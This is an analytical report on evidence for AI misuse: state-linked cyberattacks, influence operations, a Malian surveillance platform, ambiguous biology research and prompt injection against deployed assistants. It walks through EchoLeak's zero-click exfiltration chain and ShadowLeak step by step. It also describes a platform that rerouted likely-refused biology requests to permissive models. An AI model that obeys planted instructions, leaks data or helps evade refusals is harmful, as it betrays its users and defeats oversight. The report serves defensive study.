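| Depth | Agents sorted stolen data by intelligence value | Several days of analysis of a drone's vision system | Over a terabyte of data from one company |

On these figures, the evidence of uplift from AI is strongest for the affiliates in speed and scale, and for GTG-20006 in depth. But the figures cover only attacks that used AI, and measuring uplift also requires an estimate of what the same attackers would have done without it.

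The uplift from AI depends heavily on what attackers are assumed to use without it. If a gang breaks into 15 companies a month with the help of agents, and would have managed five by typing every command itself, the uplift is ten. But criminals have used automated tools for decades. If the gang could have broken into 12 with ordinary scripts, the uplift from AI is only three.

The closest thing to a baseline for GTG-1002 is Klein's estimate that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. He knows the case better than almost anyone outside the group, but his estimate is still a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic also compares the campaign with an extortion operation it had reported in August 2025, in which people directed the attack much more closely. The extortionist also used Claude Code, so the comparison shows that attackers came to rely more on agents, but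 not what either attacker would have achieved without AI.

COLDRIVER, another Russian state group, offers a rough comparison for GTG-20006's malware. Shields (2025), writing for Google's Threat Intelligence Group, reports that COLDRIVER was using new malware five days after researchers exposed its old malware in May 2025. Shields doesn't know how long the replacement had been in development, so COLDRIVER may already have had it ready. Still, if a group can replace its tools in five days, agents would have to do it in hours to make a large difference. GTG-20006's agents may well have been that fast, but Anthropic gives no figure. GTG-20006's sign-in trick doesn't need AI either, because Midnight Blizzard has used it since August 2024.

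ShinyHunters carried out large thefts before these cases, so it should be possible to compare how long its earlier break-ins took, but Anthropic's report doesn't do this. The 34 hours are also hard to interpret, because a simple script can copy 2,100 records in seconds once someone knows where they are. If the agents saved time, it was probably in finding the records and working out how to reach them. This fits Anthropic's claim that AI makes unfamiliar systems easy to understand, and it may be the best evidence of uplift in the three cases, because an ordinary script can't do that.

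More broadly, Anthropic claims that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That seems likely for the affiliates, some of whom didn't understand the systems they were attacking. A proper test would give two equally skilled teams identical practice networks, equip one team with agents and the other with the best conventional tools, and compare how far each got in a day.

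More autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step. Anthropic also found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Verizon similarly concluded that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster and more often.

### What outsiders have confirmed

The hotel attacks are the best supported by outside evidence. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, which offered the guests malware. Microsoft described the same method on 31 July, almost six weeks before Anthropic's report. Microsoft dates the attacks to early May and attributes them to a part of Midnight Blizzard that it calls Storm-2945.

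The two accounts also agree on smaller points. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found a program that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service". Microsoft had not yet established how the attackers got into the WiFi networks, but noticed that many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems, as one would expect if the attackers had gone through a few suppliers.

Microsoft also supports some of Anthropic's claims about AI. It says the group used AI in a significant portion of these operations and changed its malware rapidly. One program contained comments explaining how each part avoided Microsoft's detection, and Microsoft thinks AI may have helped write it. But Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so some of what it knows about the group's use of AI may have come from them. Its account of the infected networks and the malware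 is better independent evidence than its statements about AI.

The security firm ReliaQuest published its own findings a week before Microsoft did. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* reports that ReliaQuest found compromised equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia, mostly at hotels. ReliaQuest thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, which is separate from the SVR. So there is very good evidence that someone attacked hotel networks in this way, but weaker evidence about which Russian agency was responsible.

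ReliaQuest also concluded that the campaign targeted business travellers in general, from banks, law firms and health care. Anthropic says the actor was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Both could be right, because a compromised hotel network captures traffic from everyone who connects to it. ReliaQuest could see whose traffic was captured, while Anthropic could see whom the actor wanted to pursue afterwards.

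Microsoft's report on the hotels doesn't cover GTG-20006's theft of drone technology or the identity records from North Africa. Anthropic's report is the main evidence for both, and for the part AI played in the ShinyHunters thefts. Anthropic doesn't name the airline, the energy company or the software providers involved, which protects the victims but prevents outsiders from matching the report to known breaches. The owner of the stolen AI key can check part of the story better than most, because its usage records should include three weeks of the attackers' requests.

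## Influence, surveillance and biological research: what account data could not show

Break-ins leave traces on the victim's network, which let Microsoft confirm part of Anthropic's account of the hotel attacks. Other kinds of misuse leave fewer traces. A developer can have everything that a propagandist, a surveillance contractor or a biologist typed and still not know whether the propaganda reached anyone, whether the surveillance system works, or how the biologist intends to use the research. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI published cases of each kind in September and October 2026.

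### Russian operators and their reports to the boss

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI had banned the accounts behind both.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. The operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center in the name of an invented woman, Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

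ChatGPT wrote little of what the public saw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI learned a lot from these reports about how the operation worked. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by NBC News, they discussed salaries, hiring and firing, so OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the centre and were not just observing it.

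But people who write to their boss have a reason to exaggerate. In CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI says the operators asked its models to find incidents in the target countries they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them.

This makes the reports hard to trust even when they describe something real, as with the operation's greatest apparent success. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a report by NPR, the Peruvian outlet Extra confirmed one such event. A Polish news story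 about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

There is good outside evidence for the event, the press coverage and the politician's reaction. The evidence that the fake email caused the event is weaker, because an operator could have read about the event in the newspaper and claimed credit for it. Lautman adds in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators reported receiving photographs from some of the schools. Photographs that never appeared in the press would support their claim. Stronger evidence would be the email itself, produced by a school, or a ChatGPT conversation in which the operators discussed the event before any newspaper mentioned it.

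### How the Breakout Scale works

OpenAI gave Dark Clark a 5 on the Breakout Scale, which rates an influence operation by how far its material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the six-category scale, and Anthropic also uses it.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts about Kenyan politics, many praising a minister (Anthropic) |
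| 2 | It appears on several platforms without spreading further, or spreads to new communities on one | The Iranian operation's social media comments (OpenAI) |
| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood with about 300 fake influencer accounts (Anthropic) |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | The Iranian operation's articles (OpenAI) |
| 5 | Politicians or other prominent people repeat it or respond to it | Dark Clark (OpenAI) |
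| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None in these reports |

Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI had placed in Category 5. According to CNA, this was because the campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment in public. Some of these comments were denials. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government officially denied it, according to 24 Chasa. Denials are useful evidence because anyone can look them up, and governments rarely deny rumours that nobody has heard.

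But the scale measures spread, not persuasion. Bolivia's denial counts towards a high rating, but it may have convinced most listeners that the recording was fake. A middling rating doesn't guarantee much of an audience either. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts behind a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia and placed it at the low end of Category 3. Tom's Hardware judged in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* that it had reached almost no one.

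A rating can also be wrong if it relies on what the operators say about themselves. For example, OpenAI placed an earlier Russian operation, Stop News, in Category 3 largely because of the operation's "partnerships" with other organisations. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that outside researchers had since shown that these partnerships were probably fictional.

### Checking seven invented journalists

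OpenAI's other case, an Iranian operation it calls Bogus Bylines, was easier to check because its articles were public. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and had it draft emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets.

OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters identified some of them. KJZZ named Middle East Monitor, a British site, and the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in Middle East Monitor alone. Journalists could count these articles without seeing any ChatGPT conversations, a kind of confirmation that most threat reports lack.

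Other platforms provided evidence of where the authors actually were. One author, Ervin B. Hoskins, described himself as an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X's transparency data linked his account to an Android app in West Asia, and that Instagram's showed his account there was based in Iran. Both companies collected this information independently of OpenAI.

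Knowing where operators are, however, does not show who employs them. OpenAI thought the Iranian operators looked like a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify the firm or the client. It had a slightly better lead on Dark Clark, whose operators asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is believed to be a successor to the influence network of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. An employee of Politology might ask about it that often, but so might a competitor or someone hoping for a job there. OpenAI reported the connection without attributing the operation to Politology.

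The size of the audience is also uncertain. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, but most followers of a page never read any given article. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says that the operators' internal reports seemed to inflate the campaign's effect through misleading calculations. The outlets' editors could settle the question by publishing how many people opened each article.

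OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and concludes that operations that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. That seems likely, but a published article is also much easier to find than a message passed around private WhatsApp groups, so investigators may be underestimating how far material spreads by other routes.

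Sometimes the developer has only part of the evidence and the rest is public. Anthropic links the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In that campaign, an operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. The Council meets in public, so someone with both the drafts and the recordings of its meetings could compare them.

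### Lakana 360: a surveillance system that outlasted the ban

Intelligence services don't want their work seen, so when a developer reports that one has misused its model, outsiders have far less to check than they do with propaganda, which is meant to be seen.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a surveillance platform called Lakana 360, which a single Claude subscriber built for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic believes he was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako. He used Claude for most of the engineering, which would normally have required a team.

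According to Anthropic, the platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. It can also write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, but the consultant had this requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers.

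The figure of 25 million counts SIM cards, and many people own more than one. It also describes the platform's coverage, not how many people the agency has investigated. A developer can see code in the consultant's conversations that requests call records from a phone network, but not whether the network ever sends them. Anthropic says the agency deployed the platform, but gives no number of dossiers and no example of anyone harmed by one.

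Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with repairs and new features but could not shut down the platform. When an officer enters a phone number, software on the agency's own computers gathers the records, and a language model on the same premises writes the dossier. Claude helped write the software but is not used when it runs, so nothing passes through Anthropic's machines.

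A ban achieves more when an operation relies on the model for its daily work. Anthropic also found a Chinese religious affairs office using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts. Claude translated sources and drafted dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and others. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the office had to find another model or more analysts, but it kept the dossiers it already had.

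Acting early also helps. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a commercial surveillance firm called S2T. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the firm had used the later stages on real targets. But surveillance work is harder to recognise at an early stage. A program that matches call records to customers could just as well be for a phone company's billing. In another case, involving two Iranian security units, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build profiling tools.

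The S2T case had good outside evidence. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described one of the firm's products, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The product's features closely matched what Anthropic saw three years later. No similar evidence has surfaced for Lakana 360. Useful evidence would include a contract, technical records from a mobile operator, or court files quoting intercepted calls. The mobile operators know best whether the agency has access to their networks, but they can hardly speak freely while operating in Mali.

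Anthropic cites Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, which have documented how Mali's security services detain and abduct opposition figures and journalists. This is a strong reason to worry about how the agency would use such a platform, but it doesn't show that the platform has helped the agency find anyone. The Human Rights Watch document dates from February 2025, well before Anthropic's report. Developers often respond to a threat by alerting the authorities, but that is of little use inside Mali when the customer is the state's own intelligence service.

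### Five biology cases with no proven intent

The design of Lakana 360 made its purpose clear. In the same report, Anthropic presents five cases of biological research whose purpose it could not determine, even though it could follow the work closely. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. To protect them, it also withholds the names of their institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot investigate further.

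The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might help develop vaccines but might also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians would do the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further because of this discrepancy and the subject of the research.

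The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service to hide its content. If Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

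Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator returned within days. He then described a task to Claude as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, and had it write much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models.

In the other cases:

- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with Claude, from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The researcher used a privacy-focused email service and a rented American server.
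- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour, for a state-associated laboratory that planned to study the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- A state-supported researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing similar molecules.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

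Any of these requests could have come from a scientist working on a medicine. Anthropic argues that users who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be amateurs, and that a more sophisticated group would make sure each request had an innocent explanation. Its investigators therefore paid more attention to who the users were, where they worked and what they tried to hide.

How much such a sign should count depends on how much more common it is among hostile users than among honest ones:

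odds after the sign = odds before × (share of hostile users who show it / share of honest users who show it)

Suppose that one in 1,000 virologists using a model is working on a weapon, which gives odds of 1 to 999. A request for help with a grant application barely changes these odds, because honest virologists write grant applications too. Hiding one's location also barely changes them in a country where Anthropic offers no service, since everyone there has to do it to use Claude. Suppose also that a mismatch between civilian researchers and a military laboratory is ten times as common among hostile users, and avoiding the safety filters is five times as common. Together, these two signs raise the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

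These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, which they may not be. In this example, the context makes a weapon fifty times as likely, but 19 out of 20 such users would still be innocent. This is why Anthropic could reasonably find the context alarming and still decline to accuse anyone.

Even the scientists may not know what their research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. If Claude had asked one of those researchers about the purpose of the work, they would have sincerely given a false answer.

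Evidence of intent would have to come from the institutions. A funder has the full proposal and the names of those who approved it. A laboratory's safety committee knows which experiments it has allowed, and inspectors could compare the stated purpose with the equipment and materials on site. But the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors, so a government that wants to keep such work secret can usually refuse a visit. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they would rarely tell an AI company.

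### When a ban is worth the risk of a mistake

A developer has to decide whether to ban a user long before most of this evidence arrives. If p is the probability that the user is doing serious harm, H is the harm that a ban would prevent, and C is the cost of a ban to an honest user, then a ban is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If there is a 5% chance that an account is being misused, a ban is justified only if it prevents more than 19 times the harm that banning a legitimate user would cause. A pandemic would be millions of times worse than a scientist losing access to Claude, but only the harm that the ban itself prevents counts. Banning the platform for virologists probably prevented very little, because it was back within days and could send questions to other companies' models. For Lakana 360, misuse was almost certain, but the ban again prevented little harm because the agency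 already had the software.

An Iranian journalist in exile might write under a pen name, hide her location, and use ChatGPT to improve her English and pitch articles to editors. From her account alone, she would look a lot like the Bogus Bylines operation. If OpenAI banned her by mistake, she would lose a useful tool and perhaps a few commissions. If it also passed her details to the authorities, as it did with information about Bogus Bylines, the consequences could be much worse, and restoring her account would not undo them. It would be sensible to require stronger evidence before sharing a user's identity than before closing an account.

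A telecoms engineer in Bamako who builds fraud detection software would write code that resembles parts of Lakana 360. A sudden ban could leave a half-finished system that nobody else understands. The AI developer could ask for proof of the client and the legal basis for collecting the data, which an honest engineer should be able to provide.

Military institutes also develop vaccines, so mistakenly banning their biologists could delay that work. Resellers make such mistakes more likely because unrelated customers share one account. The account behind the grant application on smallpox-family viruses served more than a dozen customers, and banning it cut off all of them because of what one had written. Some may not have known that the reseller was breaking Anthropic's rules.

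In all five cases, the users had broken Anthropic's rules on where people may use Claude, so Anthropic did not have to prove intent to ban them. The bans are therefore easy to justify, but they are not evidence that the scientists were dangerous, because an honest researcher in the same country would have broken the same rule.

Restricting what a user can do is often better than a ban. Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird flu researcher on its weakest models, where the company estimates that Claude provided mostly clerical help. This limits the harm a hostile researcher can do, while an honest one still gets some help. But such restrictions also hinder honest biologists, because Anthropic's newer models, such as Fable 5, block a wide range of questions with both medical and military uses. Anthropic could exempt scientists who prove who they are, as it does for security professionals. That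 would confirm where a virologist works but not what the work is for, and most of the scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, could have passed the same check.

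## Attacks on deployed assistants and agents: EchoLeak and OpenClaw

Most of the cases so far involve people who set out to misuse a model. In prompt injection, an attacker takes control of an honest user's assistant by putting instructions in text the assistant will read.

### Instructions and data in the same text

When an employee asks an AI assistant about a project, ordinary software searches the company's mail and documents and copies passages that look relevant into the model's input alongside the question. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that if one of those passages is an email from a stranger, the stranger can use it to give the model instructions.

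Older software had a similar flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for a name. Programmers can reliably prevent this because database commands follow a strict grammar, which lets a program keep the command and the name apart. Ordinary language doesn't allow this separation, because the same words can be an order or information. "Send the March figures to the auditors" is an order when the employee types it, but only information when it appears in a forwarded email.

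Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The clinics' support agent from the earlier example has all three if it also reads support tickets, since it can open the patient database and connect to servers abroad. Removing any one of the three would prevent this kind of data theft but not every attack, because an agent that can't send anything out can still delete files.

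### How EchoLeak worked

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's office programs, and it can read any mail or file that its user can open. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like ordinary business, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
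2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search retrieves the email alongside private files.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model puts sensitive details from the files into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removes ordinary outside links from answers, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved addresses, so the attacker has routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list.
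5. The Teams service requests the image from the attacker's server, which records the address and the stolen data in it.

The employee clicks nothing and sees, at most, a broken image. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June.

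Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. No victims are known, but outsiders can't easily confirm that there were none. Microsoft was in a much better position to check than its customers, who would have to find an ordinary-looking email and a request to a Microsoft service.

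Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in real use. The attack worked on a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it. Willison had seen the same basic pattern in a dozen other products, but EchoLeak was new in that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

Even the severity of the flaw was open to interpretation. On a scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft rated it 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows how they got there. Both gave 3.9 points for how easy the attack is. Microsoft gave 4.7 points for the damage and the US database gave 3.6, partly because only Microsoft counted a small risk that an attacker could alter data. Microsoft also judged that the attack reached beyond the faulty component, and under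 the scoring rules this multiplies the total by 1.08:

Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

US database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an assistant and the files it reads are one system or two.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent had access to a user's Gmail account and could browse the web. An email with visually hidden instructions made it find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request came from the AI provider's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen the data leave.

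### OpenClaw and its exposed installations

Unlike Copilot and ChatGPT, which run on servers that large companies maintain, OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install and run themselves. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot, and it was briefly called Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Users can connect it to their email, calendar, messaging apps and smart home devices, and have it act for them around the clock. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz quotes Steinberger's warning: "Most non-techies should not install this."

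By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but many users wanted to reach it from anywhere, so they put it on a rented server and changed the setting. OpenClaw then blocked their connections and displayed a warning, so they looked for workarounds. Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, found two common ones. Some users installed a second program that forwarded requests from the internet. OpenClaw treated these requests as coming from its own computer, so it could let anyone in. Others switched off the check on which device was connecting. OpenClaw still required a password, but it allowed one as short as the single letter "a".

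Several security companies scanned the internet for these installations, and their counts differed widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Bitsight found over 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* later reported its running count. On 31 March, Censys found 63,070, which *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes as a sharp fall from the February peak.

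Differences in method explain some of the spread. Censys's January search looked for control pages titled with either of OpenClaw's two earlier names, so it would have missed any page that already displayed the new one. Bitsight checked OpenClaw's usual port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections) once a day, and missed installations that used a different port. Its total is also cumulative. If 10,000 installations are online on any given day, and 1,000 of them are replaced by new ones each day, 13 daily scans will find 22,000 different installations.

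These figures count installations, not hijacked agents. Most of the installations Censys found still asked for an access token. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of the 40,214 it found, or about a third. It also linked 549 to earlier breach activity, but some of those breaches may have happened before anyone installed OpenClaw, so the link doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them.

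Decoy servers offer better evidence of what attackers were trying to do. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and sent commands directly to the software around it. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 queries for files belonging to OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April, a modest number for five weeks.

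Keeping an agent off the public internet reduced the danger but did not remove it. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of add-ons for agents, cites a flaw called ClawJacked that could let a malicious website hijack an agent running on a visitor's computer. It also cites a security advisory about attackers planting instructions in OpenClaw's logs, which an agent may later read, for example when its owner asks why something crashed.

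### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can extend their agents with "skills", packages of instructions and code from a marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 were malicious. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of these falsely listed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs, as software the skill needed to work. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes similar skills, reported by Trend Micro, that hid the installation commands in encoded text so that a casual reader would not recognise them.

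Koi (2026) updated its count on 16 February to 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share had fallen from 12% to under 8% because the marketplace was growing even faster. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean users were safer, because people don't choose skills at random and attackers imitate popular ones.

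### What users reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines problems reported by OpenClaw's users and developers. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin collected over 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, had two AI models pick out those that might concern security, and read the 1,218 posts that both models selected. Of these, 162 described a concrete problem. They added 180 security reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page, where its developers track faults. Across both sources, they identified 521 weaknesses, most of which involved poor access control, leaked data, injected commands or unsafe execution.

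Some of these problems arose without an attacker. In one pattern the researchers reconstructed from a Reddit post, a user asks OpenClaw to find a fault in a project. The agent reads the configuration files, which contain passwords and access keys, and repeats some of them in its answer. If it answers in a shared work channel, everyone there can see them.

Akhond and colleagues counted 521 reported problems but did not test whether attackers could exploit them. The study may also have missed many reports. The researchers checked 300 of the roughly 24,000 posts that their filter had rejected and found no mistakes. But if only 0.7% of the rejected posts were mistakes, the study would have missed almost 170 reports, as many as it found on Reddit. A sample of 300 would fail to reveal that error rate about one time in eight.

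### Why the model's developer might not notice

Security researchers found EchoLeak by attacking a product, the exposed installations by scanning the internet, and the malicious skills by reading code. A developer monitoring conversations with its model would have had trouble finding any of these problems.

In a prompt injection, the model's developer receives the hostile text because the model has to read it. But EchoLeak's email was written to look like an ordinary request between colleagues, and millions of real emails contain such requests. Business customers' conversations may also be exempt from storage or analysis. When an attacker gets into someone's OpenClaw control page, the attacker's requests come through the owner's account and look like the owner's. A malicious skill may leave no sign of the attack in the conversation, since Atomic Stealer runs on the victim's Mac without needing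 a language model. And because OpenClaw works with many companies' models, each developer sees only some of its users.

ShadowLeak is an exception. OpenAI ran both the model and the agent's browser, so it was better placed than the customer to notice the outgoing request.

Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, warn that an agent's own logs may not match what it did, and that someone could alter them before anyone checks. A clinic's firewall is a better source because it records each connection regardless of what the agent logs.

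### Vulnerability records, incident databases and breach notices

A vulnerability record gives a flaw a unique number (EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711), describes it, and lists the affected versions so that owners know whether to update. These records suit software like OpenClaw, which people run themselves, but they depend on owners to act. Cruz found that people were still setting up Moltbot after it was renamed OpenClaw, even though versions from before the change could run without a password.

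Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer at once, so the record has no version number to list and serves mainly as a public acknowledgement that the flaw existed. Some of the information added to it automatically makes little sense for a hosted service. In November 2026, 18 months after the fix, a forecast attached to the record still gave a 7% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak in the following 30 days.

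Nichols and colleagues point out that agents are hard to track by version. Copies of an ordinary program should behave alike if they are the same version, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its tools and what it has stored in memory. If two clinics ran the same release of the support agent and only one copy had a planted instruction in its memory, the version number would not show which.

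Incident databases record events rather than flaws. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, many of them from the press. It can include cases that would never get a vulnerability record, such as an agent deleting its owner's mail. But the victim of a successful prompt injection may not notice it, and an incident that nobody notices can't get into the database.

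Data protection authorities learn of some breaches that never reach the press, because organisations have to report them. On 14 September 2026, Spain's authority, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first report of a breach carried out by an AI agent. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the agent logged into an organisation's system, searched for weaknesses on its own, then altered personal data and viewed invoices. The attacker used the agent as a tool, whereas in EchoLeak the attacker exploited the victim's own assistant.

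According to Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026), the AEPD told the news agency EFE that its information came from the affected organisation and still needed analysis, and that one notice could not establish a statistical trend. The analysis would need to cover how the organisation knew that an agent was responsible, because a fast script can leave similar traces.

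The total number of notices doesn't show how common such attacks are either. AEPD (2026) counted 4,494 in the 12 months to June 2026, so a single agent case is a tiny share. Monthly notices jumped from 287 in February to 786 in March and stayed above 500 until June. This rise may not be due to the spread of AI agents, because one break-in at a large supplier can also produce notices from hundreds of its customers.

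### Can anyone remove the flaw?

Reddy and Gujral want to address prompt injection at its source by separating trusted from untrusted text. Software could place markers around every email from outside the company, and developers could instruct the model never to obey anything between them. They think strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Nichols and colleagues also list separating data from instructions among the approaches that could make agents more robust.

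But the markers are also text, and the model follows them only as far as its training makes it. Rescorla argues that training can't guarantee how a model will behave on new inputs, especially inputs an attacker has designed to confuse it. He thinks nobody yet knows how to secure an agent completely, so companies should assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

Measured success rates need careful reading here. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it worked in 100% of repeated tests, but that describes one attack on one product before any fix. A defence that stops 99% of attacks sounds much more reassuring. But suppose an attacker sends 200 differently worded emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success:

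chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Real attacks are not independent, and an attacker who finds one wording that works may be able to use it on everyone. A defence's average score against a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will withstand someone who keeps trying.

There is no agreed way to measure the security of AI agents yet. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute NIST, has asked the public for methods of measuring and improving it. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) summarises a reply from two American computing research bodies. They consider several problems unsolved, including how to give an agent passwords safely, who is accountable when its security fails, and how to stop one compromised agent from misleading others. They want NIST to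 explain what "human in the loop" should mean in practice, and to create incentives for companies to build in security from the start.

Containment can also fail, as it did when EchoLeak used Teams to get around Copilot's list of approved addresses. But such a hole is easier to close permanently. If a company stops the Teams service from forwarding such requests, rewording the email won't reopen that route, whereas a filter that catches one hostile email may miss another worded differently. Rescorla therefore has the better argument for now, though separating text is still useful as an extra layer of defence.

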